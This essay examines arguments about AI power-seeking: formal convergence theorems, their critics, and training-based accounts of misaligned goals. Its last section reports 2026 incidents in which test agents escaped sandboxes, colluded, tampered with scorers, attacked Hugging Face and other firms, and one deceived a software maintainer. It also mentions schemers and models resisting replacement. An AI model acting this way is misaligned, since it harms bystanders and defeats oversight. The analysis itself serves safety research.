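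Relabelling weakens the result, as one of Tarsney's examples shows. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent will go up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1. The two preferences are equally likely, so the additional lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

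The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has warned that some definitions of power make it trivial that agents with different goals would find it useful. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition. Tarsney grants that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but points out that they have consequences. If one position is better than another by interiority, any of his random agents will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the better one.

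But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proved that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still be convergent, even weakly. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent can choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/4 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds one outcome terrible (worth 0) and the rest fine (worth 1) has an expected value of 1 from the veto and 11/12 from the boost. An agent that finds one outcome wonderful (worth 1) and the rest worthless has an expected value of 1/9 from the veto and 1/4 from the boost. So predicting which option a random agent would probably choose requires knowing more about its likely goals.

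The ambiguity disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximizer could do better, whether it wanted to avoid the worst outcome or secure the best, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more in such cases, unless the agent's prospects are already excellent or the attempt would require it to sacrifice a great deal. It predicts less about AIs in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and a bid for power can rule out a quiet life.

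Someone can also have power in Tarsney's sense without taking anything from anyone else. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power leads to conflict when people, or people and machines, want different things and won't defer to one another.

### From possible goals to real AIs

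Gallow agrees that some goals are convergent but doubts that power-seeking is one of them. As Thorstad reports, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an AI's designers, the only convergent goals are keeping options open, keeping one's current goals and leaving less to chance. He also argues that disempowering humanity might reduce an AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

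That objection works better against the claim that an AI would kill people than against the claim that it would control them. An AI that had taken control could still leave everyone alone or hand control back, but it couldn't undo an extinction. Gallow adds, however, that tending to preserve options is different from tending to make them as secure as possible. An AI might therefore keep its options open without taking control of people to secure them.

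Thorstad raises three challenges to Turner and colleagues, the first of which he calls *premise shifting*. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems mainly concern agents that avoid shutdown. If an AI is already trying to take over, its ability to avoid shutdown may leave people unable to stop it, but a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show that an AI would try to take over. Nor is it enough to show that agents seek power in the formal sense of being better placed to achieve their goals, because an agent might seek that power to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

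A defender can answer that an AI people can't switch off has already taken something important from them, and that it might have to disarm a lot of people to stay on. This is a fair point if people are trying to switch the AI off. But an AI can also avoid shutdown by doing good work, much as employees avoid being fired, and the theorems don't distinguish between these methods.

The Dreamland problem is more damaging. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting a different number of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the ranking example, if staying on leads to 9 outcomes and Dreamland has 90 states, an agent with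 a random ranking prefers Dreamland with probability 90/99, or about 91%.

If that prediction is right, developers can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland. But it may be wrong, because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents want, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state either.

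A defender could count only outcomes that differ in ways an agent might care about, instead of counting all states. Staying on would probably still lead to more such outcomes than counting sheep would. But to decide which differences matter, the defender has to assume something about the agent's goals, and the theorems were meant to avoid such assumptions.

Thorstad's third challenge is that reshuffled goals are *motivationally inert*, meaning that they don't move anyone to act. Suppose an agent in Turner's example values shutdown at 3, both places in the left room at 2, both places in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. It will shut itself down. If shutdown swapped values with a place in the right room, the agent would go right instead, and most reshufflings would make it avoid shutdown. But the agent acts on the values it has, so the reshuffled versions matter only if it could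 easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think a slightly different upbringing would have swapped those values. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of ways to reshuffle his values so that a crime comes out best, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

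A defender can answer that developers have less reason to be confident about an AI's values than Thorstad has about his own. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. That is true, but the theorems don't establish that the chance is 50%. That figure comes from treating all goals equally, and training favors some goals over others.

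Turner now thinks the theorems have little relevance to real AI. In 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post explaining the first paper, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". A year later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems. His main objection is that reward in modern training controls how strongly each experience changes the network, rather than giving it a goal, and the network may never aim at reward. So even if most reward functions favour power, it doesn't follow that networks trained on them would seek it.

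The essay also quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on why counting is a poor way to predict what training produces. Almost all the functions that fit a network's training data perfectly give wrong answers on new data. If counting were a good guide, trained networks would almost never give right answers on new data, yet they often do.

One critic, in the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, replied that if an AI would be misaligned even when learning worked perfectly, flaws in the learning are unlikely to fix it. The critic compared this to hoping a rocket will reach the moon because the equations left out some errors. This is a good reply when the reward is bad, but the theorems don't show that developers will choose a bad reward. Turner's essay leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously, which are the systems most like the agents in the theorems.

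The theorems show that a machine could seek power without a humanlike craving for it. In the environments they cover, at least as many versions of any reward function favour keeping options open as favour giving them up, and the agent needs no motive beyond the reward. Predicting whether a real AI would seek power also requires knowing how likely its training is to produce each of those goals.

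## Does the argument fail if nobody would build a paperclip maximizer?

No company is trying to fill the universe with paperclips, and neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky expected one to. People who object to the example for this reason may mean that the goal is arbitrary, that nobody would choose it, or that training wouldn't produce it, and some of these objections weaken the argument more than others.

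The paperclip goal is arbitrary, but ruling it out doesn't refute the argument, because instrumental convergence covers a wide range of goals. These include making stamps or diamonds and calculating digits of pi.

Nobody would choose to have an AI make paperclips at any cost, which counts against the story in which someone gives that order. But people might well choose other goals that leave out just as much of what people care about. When Grace sets out the case she goes on to criticize, she mentions an AI whose sole objective is to maximize a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm everyone else. Paperclips are therefore a poor illustration, but the objection removes the danger only if the goals people do choose are safe.

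The objection about training is more serious. The convergence claim is about what an AI would have reason to do if it had a certain goal. Forecasting what will happen also requires estimating how likely real systems are to have such goals. If training reliably produced AIs that did what people asked and stopped when people objected, the convergence claim could be true of every possible paperclip maximizer even though none would ever exist. But critics would have to rule out far more goals than making paperclips, and some researchers think training will most likely produce some strange goal.

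### Wrong goals without a foolish order

**Reward misspecification** means training a system on a measure that leaves out part of what its makers want. Thorstad cites an experiment in which researchers wanted a system to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. They rewarded it for how high one face of the red brick was when the system let go. The system learned to raise that face by turning the red brick instead of stacking it. More training on the same reward would only have made it better at turning the brick.

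**Goal misgeneralization** can happen even when the reward is right. The system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which Thorstad also cites, an agent in a simple game earned rewards by opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, so an agent that grabbed every key it saw did well. When keys were plentiful, the agent kept collecting them and neglected the chests. It had learned a goal that nobody chose and that is about as pointless as making paperclips.

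### Red barns, squirrels and sugar

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would end up with strange goals. On a question-and-answer page on the book's website, they give the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might come to care about red barns, but it might instead like moving its arm in smooth patterns, seeing bright colours or getting approving looks. They think it would most likely have many such preferences. All of these lead to a red barn in training, so nobody can tell from good results which ones the AI has. A much more intelligent AI could find ways to get bright colours that have nothing to do with barns.

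Yudkowsky and Soares draw their main evidence from human beings. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, yet few people want as many descendants as possible. Sperm and egg banks let people have hundreds of children, but hardly anyone was eager to donate. They also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay a dollar for a million children to be born, each with one of the payer's chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 49% said no. They advise readers not to take the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't typical and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

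*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also on the book's website, explains why evolution missed its target. Our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, and it was much easier for evolution to make sugar taste good than to give them a concept of healthy food and a desire for it. Sweetness was a useful guide to calories until people learned to manufacture sweets, and now the foods people find tastiest are often bad for them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave Oreos and Doritos as examples of how better technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a big one.

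Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to take similar shortcuts. A squirrel hoards nuts because it wants to, without thinking of winter. An AI might likewise pick up simple drives early in training because they happen to raise its score. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots' tendency to flatter users is one such drive. Even an AI that planned far ahead would learn from ambiguous data, because helping people and getting them to say it helped usually earn the same reward. Its friendly behaviour would be a balance between many drives, which might shift once the AI was more intelligent or had more control over its surroundings.

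The argument so far is that people can't predict what a trained AI will want. The economist Robin Hanson summarizes the book similarly in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* But an AI with unpredictable goals might still care about people, and Yudkowsky and Soares must also show that this is unlikely to conclude that everyone dies. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* they answer that caring about us in the right way is "a narrow target", and doubt that an AI would come to value people's freedom just because the idea appears in its training data.

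*Human Values Are Contingent* argues that human kindness is an accident. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use their own brain as a model because it was much like everyone else's. This may be why people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their own toe. An AI that learns to predict people from text has no human brain of its own to start from.

### Is training like evolution?

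In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that training differs from evolution in an important way. Natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns what helpfulness and honesty are from human writing before its developers start training it to behave well, so that training can build on those concepts. The AI researcher Quintin Pope made a similar objection in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand honesty without being honest, but it is surely easier to learn to care about something you already have a concept of.

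The LessWrong post *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* compares animal breeding to gradient descent, the training method that adjusts a network step by step to improve its score. Breeders know what they want and choose the animals that come closest, and this has given us dogs that are mostly safe around children. That is more encouraging than the story about sugar. But breeders have also produced dogs that struggle to breathe, and they have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves.

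Grace suspects that the errors of machine learning are smaller than those in the paperclip scenario. Yudkowsky once argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one thing, such as boredom, might lead to a future in which the same perfect moment repeats forever. Grace replies that human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet systems that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. She adds that people's values also differ, so if an AI's values differed from yours by a similar amount, its control of the future might be no worse for you than other people's. She makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have the goals its developers reward, because its real goals could be almost anything.

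The comparison with faces works best for systems that try to produce something typical. When researchers search for the image that a recognition network scores most highly, they often get patterns that no person would recognize. A maximizer's search for the highest-scoring future is more like this, so values that are nearly right in ordinary situations might still lead to very bad outcomes. Whether they do depends on how strongly the AI optimizes as well as how accurately it learned those values.

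*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay from the AI company Mechanize, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. Mechanize has a commercial interest in AI progress, but the complaint has some merit. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but it doesn't show how often this happens in AI training or how bad the results are. Carlsmith makes the related argument that evidence from AI itself should count in both directions. If a chatbot's strange behaviour in an unfamiliar situation is evidence that alignment is hard, then good behaviour in such situations should count as evidence that it is easier.

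### How wrong does a goal have to be?

Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree. One that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but that is no reason to expect it to disempower humanity. He describes two kinds of error that would be serious enough:

- **Catastrophic underweighting:** the AI gives far too little weight to the badness of some kinds of human disempowerment.
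- **Rapid swamping:** the AI values something else so much that the amount it could achieve would outweigh the badness of disempowering people.

Suppose an AI can produce 100 units of something useful by ordinary means, or 10,000 by taking permanent control of everyone's resources. It chooses the option with the higher total value after subtracting whatever weight it gives to people's loss of control.

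| The AI's values | Value per unit | Weight on people's loss of control | Total if it works normally | Total if it takes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | −990,000 |
| Slightly too keen on its work | 1.1 | 1,000,000 | 110 | −989,000 |
| Catastrophic underweighting | 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Rapid swamping | 200 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |

An AI that values its work 10% too much would still far prefer to leave people alone. It would be dangerous only if training got one of the numbers wrong by a factor of about 100 or more. Thorstad thinks that people who expect a catastrophe need to give a reason to expect errors this large, and that examples like the keys and chests don't provide one.

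The margin depends on what the AI can do, though. If taking control let it produce two million units, even the AI with the intended values would take control, because the gain would outweigh the million points it subtracts for doing so. A weight that seemed enormous when the designers chose it may be too small for a more competent system. Designers can avoid this by capping the total value of output or by ruling out taking control altogether, but safety then depends on the system learning that cap or rule correctly.

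Thorstad argues that as systems become more capable and encounter a wider range of situations, they have fewer opportunities to misgeneralize, as is true of people. Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, expects more capable systems to be harder to align. Both could be right, about different errors. Thorstad may be right about errors like collecting keys and ignoring the chests, since any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. But as systems come to know more than the people who judge their work, those people will overlook more of its flaws, and training will then reward those flaws.

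### What GPT-4o said about curing cancer

Misspecification is easy to imagine when designers have to turn a goal into a simple formula, such as maximizing the time people spend watching videos. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence would need to receive its goals this way. He draws on 2023 work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini on *language agents*, programs that use a language model to plan and act. People can give a language agent its goals in ordinary words. According to Thorstad, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini stress that language models understand morality well, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly specified request.

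Thorstad tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best available. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed some sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research, as the AI in Russell's example does. It said no, because its goal would be to save lives and "not to create unnecessary harm".

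GPT-4o's answers are good evidence that it could tell what people would want from a request that didn't spell it out. The first answer is more impressive, since nobody had yet mentioned tumors. The answers are much weaker evidence about how an AI would act. Thorstad described the terrible plan himself and asked whether the model would carry it out, and nothing depended on its answer. Developers train chatbots to give acceptable replies, so a model would probably say no regardless of what it would do if it were running a laboratory under a deadline. Thorstad notes elsewhere in the paper that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would gain little by telling us.

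Thorstad's prompt gave GPT-4o an instruction, not the final goal of curing cancer. The goals or habits the model already had from training kept it from following that instruction too literally. This is reassuring about how models handle foolish orders, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the goals that come from training, and a model's answer to a hypothetical question reveals little about those. A better test is to give an AI agent tools and a task in which a harmful shortcut would work, and watch what it does.

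### Counting possible goals

If only a few of the goals an AI might have are compatible with human survival, a superintelligence may seem likely to have one of the others. This is a *counting argument*. The post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: there are many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a version of the counting argument from an earlier report by Carlsmith. It concerns *schemers*, AIs that pretend to be aligned while planning to escape and gain power. The argument is that there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, because pretending would help with most goals, whereas an AI that isn't a schemer must have benign ones. Belrose and Pope deny that this makes schemers more likely, since training doesn't pick goals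 at random. They point out that the same kind of counting would imply that ordinary neural networks almost never work on new data, although they often do.

One can answer that networks work on new data partly because researchers spent years learning how to make them do so. They could hold back some data, test a network on it, and try again if it failed. Nobody can safely test a superintelligence this way, because researchers would have to give it a chance to take over to find out whether it would. So success with ordinary networks doesn't guarantee success in giving a superintelligence the intended goals.

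This is a good answer, but it no longer relies on counting. Its claim is that nobody yet knows how to give a superintelligence good goals and check that they have succeeded, which would be worrying even if good goals were common. The theorems about power, which treat reshuffled goals alike, have the same problem. In each case, the disagreement is over the words "without a strong reason", and settling it requires studying training.

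### The exchange over "AI Survival Stories"

In 2025 the journal *Philosophy of AI* published a debate on whether AI goals will conflict with human ones. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) starts from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming so powerful, people might ban the research, the AIs' goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might detect and disable the dangerous systems. Goldstein had been hopeful about language agents but is less hopeful here.

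They give several reasons to doubt that the AIs' goals will keep us safe. Companies will want AI workers that pursue the company's success over long periods, often against the interests of other companies and the people who depend on them. AIs would also have reason to compete with people for resources and control, whatever their final goals. And if some AIs turned out to have no interest in human affairs, developers would build others that did.

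Rory Svarc of Arb Research replies in *Defending Alignment* (2025) that conflict need not lead to destruction. Svarc notes that nation-states also plan far ahead, favour some people over others and come into conflict with the rest, yet we wouldn't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. We would want to know how it might happen, for instance through nuclear weapons, and something about the people in charge of them.

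Svarc thinks the appeal to convergence leaves a similar gap. A father needs some resources and power to look after his children, but he doesn't always do best by seeking more. Svarc argues that establishing the danger requires a much stronger claim, which he calls *Instrumental Power Risk*. It holds that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the AI's best chance of achieving everything it wants, all things considered, even if doing so destroys humanity. This resembles Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Svarc finds no argument for it in the original paper. He adds that powerful AIs may have many goals, perhaps including deference to people or respect for certain procedures.

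Svarc also examines the evidence on misgeneralization. In one case that Cappelen and colleagues rely on, researchers trained a model to ask for the value of any unknown quantity before working out a sum. When nothing was unknown, it still asked a question. He doesn't dismiss simple examples, but asking an unnecessary question is a long way from wanting to destroy humanity. The researchers who collected such cases said they had deliberately designed many of them to show the problem, so the cases are weak evidence of how common it is.

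Cappelen and colleagues answer that they claim only that alignment has a less than 90% chance of success if extremely powerful AI arrives, not that it will fail. They also think the comparison with nation-states is too comforting. States keep the peace partly because they fear each other, but people may have no way to deter a system vastly more powerful than they are. Their question also covers thousands of years, and in that time nation-states too might well cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

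For convergence, they multiply three probabilities: that an AI seeks power and self-preservation at some point; that people treat it very badly, for example by repeatedly destroying it and replacing it with better models; and that a catastrophe follows if both happen. With made-up figures of 50%, 40% and 20%, the result is 4%. They say they need convergence to reduce the chance of alignment by only a few percentage points, since it is one consideration among several. They also cite more recent experiments in which leading models deceived their developers or tried to avoid replacement, which are better evidence than the unnecessary question.

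The reply makes their position more modest and so easier to defend. Svarc is still right that convergence alone doesn't make destruction likely, but the modest position is worrying enough. In the paper's framework, humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. If alignment has a 90% chance of succeeding, and each of the other three has a 50% chance when those before it have failed, the risk is 1.25%. If alignment also has only a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%. Svarc and his opponents could disagree that much about alignment and still agree that the danger deserves serious effort.

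### How little the argument needs

Carlsmith helps identify the least the argument must assume about goals. He thinks AIs built with current techniques may well have strange motives, and he accepts that an AI that optimized the far future hard enough for slightly wrong values would leave a world almost worthless to us. But people don't have to build AIs that choose actions for their distant results. They can aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people or seize control, whatever the results of refusing.

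Such an AI could have quite inhuman reasons for refusing power, as long as it did refuse in the situations it actually met. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier, which makes mistakes that no person would make but can be reliable enough to use. He warns, however, that an AI with some long-term goals might respond to a forbidden plan by looking for the most similar one its scruples allowed, and that people would find it harder to predict how strange scruples would apply in a new situation. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs turning down power when they are smarter than people and have alien motives, although he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it might work.

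The number of powerful AIs also matters. Cappelen and colleagues describe a very simple model in which people facing a single superintelligence survive only if it is aligned. If there are many superintelligences and they bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones secure a share of the world's resources for people, roughly in proportion to how many of the AIs are aligned. But the misaligned ones might fight, or might find it easy to destroy humanity even with aligned AIs around. So one AI with bad goals is enough for a catastrophe only if neither people nor other AIs can stop it.

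The argument therefore needs a real chance that at least one AI, when nobody can stop it, will care more about something that permanent control would bring than about everything that counts against taking control, including people's wishes and any rules it has learned. A paperclip maximizer would meet this condition, but so could an AI that wanted to keep a hospital running and cared too little about who was in charge. The AI's goal doesn't have to be pointless, and the AI doesn't need a single overriding goal. Nor does the argument require most possible goals to be dangerous, or most AIs to have dangerous goals.

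## Have real AI systems done harm while pursuing ordinary tasks?

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside organizations' systems while working on assigned tasks, though nobody had asked them to attack those organizations. People were able to stop the models, so none of these cases could have become the catastrophe in the paperclip scenario, but they show how capable systems treated bystanders when a task was hard to complete in the intended way.

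All the incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, so the tasks were ordinary only in a limited sense. In a typical test, called a *capture-the-flag* exercise, the tester hides a piece of data (the flag) on a simulated network and asks an AI agent to break in and retrieve it. An agent is a running copy of a model that can use software tools and work through many steps by itself. Developers run these tests to learn what a model could do for a real attacker. The agents were therefore meant to attack the simulated network, but that doesn't explain why they attacked people who had nothing to do with the test.

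### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a flag. OpenAI gave the tasks to several models, mainly an internal research model. The agents had weaker safeguards than the public versions and ran in isolated virtual computers, where they were supposed to have no internet access or contact with each other.

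They got both by exploiting weaknesses in a shared service for installing software. Agents had been doing this in training runs since May. In early July, OpenAI's security team repaired the service after an outage, but the people in charge didn't realize that agents had been using it as a message board. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another message board.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials for its internal messaging and some private data. They also broke into an application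 belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack until 20 July. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

OpenAI names cheating as a main cause, because the agents were looking for solutions online. METR describes the motive more specifically. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But some had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. So they tried to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check,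 so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The ExploitGym agents were a little like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips. Their goal was small and finite, and they had in effect already reached it, but they kept going for days because they weren't sure they had. Unlike Bostrom's agent, they had a specific reason to expect failure.

The agents also pursued some of the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Self-preservation is harder to find. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that agents recruited "sacrificial" volunteers, who ended their own runs so the others could learn how the scorer reacted. Bostrom had said that the survival of a single copy may hardly matter to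 software, but these volunteers also gave up their own tasks to help with other agents' tasks. A strict maximizer would do that only if helping the group also served its own goal.

Some agents read the message board, noted that the others were doing something clearly unethical, and left. A few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. One agent hesitated because its task didn't cover Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

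OpenAI lists four kinds of misaligned behaviour that contributed: cheating for a higher score, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also found that elaborate cheating had been reinforced and become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. This is reward misspecification, as in the red Lego brick experiment, but in a much more capable system. It also somewhat supports the training reading of the paperclip scenario, since OpenAI never asked for a model inclined to tamper with its surroundings.

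The two reports agree on the main facts, but OpenAI drew on METR's findings, so they aren't separate confirmations. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and it acknowledges that it made some edits partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected that nobody in another industry would call this independent. The arrangement gives readers more reason to be cautious about what the report leaves out than to doubt what it includes, most of which is embarrassing to OpenAI.

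### Tests with an open door

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its Claude models had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations. All six runs used tests from Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

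Three models were involved, and each reacted differently when there were signs that its target was real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real web domain. In four runs it had trouble reaching the simulated target and attacked the real company instead, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognized each time that the system was real, and it carried on. In two of the runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
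- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early in the run, its reasoning noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
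- **An internal research model** couldn't reach its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the company was real and had no connection with the exercise, and it stopped.

Other developers had also used Irregular's tests. In an account of tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models mistook a real website for the simulated target and broke into it. Meta said that one of its models had breached a third party's service during an Irregular test, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May, as Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*. Willison (2026) quotes press coverage in which Google says Gemini ended each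 intrusion after determining the company was real.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular blames its own set-up. It had checked whether the fictional company's name was in use but missed an obscure real domain. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It doesn't think they reveal much about any particular model, because most leading models could have broken into such a poorly protected site. Anthropic likewise considers its cases closer to operational failures than to alignment failures.

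### The UK institute's test

The *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

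Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere, because one agent took most of the actions over a sustained period, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

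According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete its task and kept searching until it found a way that involved deceiving people. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, forbidden it from doing so, or limited how it could use the internet. Some prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible within its intended scope. AISI doesn't think these errors fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

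### Skilled pursuit of a task, or a badly run test?

A badly configured test can let an agent reach outsiders, but the configuration error doesn't always explain why the agent attacked them, particularly if the agent had identified them as real.

| Agents | How they got online | Did they recognize that they had left the exercise? | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models, ExploitGym | Broke through the barrier | Often | About 700 joined the attack, some refused |
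| Claude Opus 4.7 | Testers left access open by mistake | Yes, though two runs explained it away | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5, Irregular's test | Testers left access open by mistake | Suspected it, then decided otherwise | Carried on |
| Anthropic's research model | Testers left access open by mistake | Yes, late in the run | Stopped |
| Gemini | Testers left access open by mistake | Yes, according to Google | Stopped |
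| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | AISI allowed it | Unclear | Carried on |

Bad configuration is a good explanation of most of what happened in Irregular's tests. A human contestant who had been told that everything on the network was simulated might well have attacked the same website. Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and two of the models in the table stopped once they recognized that the system was real. But bad configuration doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing the same thing.

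It is much weaker for Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had to defeat the barrier before they could reach anyone, and METR found agents that joined the attack despite recognizing it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI also made operational mistakes. It had monitoring software that could have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running it on these tests. Monitoring would have limited the damage without changing what the agents were trying to do.

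However, the agents' behaviour depended heavily on their instructions and surroundings. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model used the public ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. This is good evidence that the models had no single overriding goal, because a true paperclip maximizer wouldn't become so much safer under different instructions unless they changed what it expected to work. But a low rate can still mean several attacks for a developer that runs agents in large numbers. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, ten thousand runs would produce about ten attacks.

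In Thorstad's terms, the incidents support Goal Pursuit, at least for these models and these tasks. The agents acquired access and credentials to help them complete their tasks, to other people's detriment. There is no sign of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the reports suggests that any of them sought lasting control over people. Greenblatt adds that even when OpenAI's agents tampered with records of their own behaviour, which they did to influence the scorer, they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

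A critic argues in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as a mostly ordinary one. OpenAI does call the incident a "warning shot", as does one of METR's investigators in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The causes OpenAI lists are ordinary, but that isn't reassuring, because the paperclip argument doesn't depend on unusual causes.

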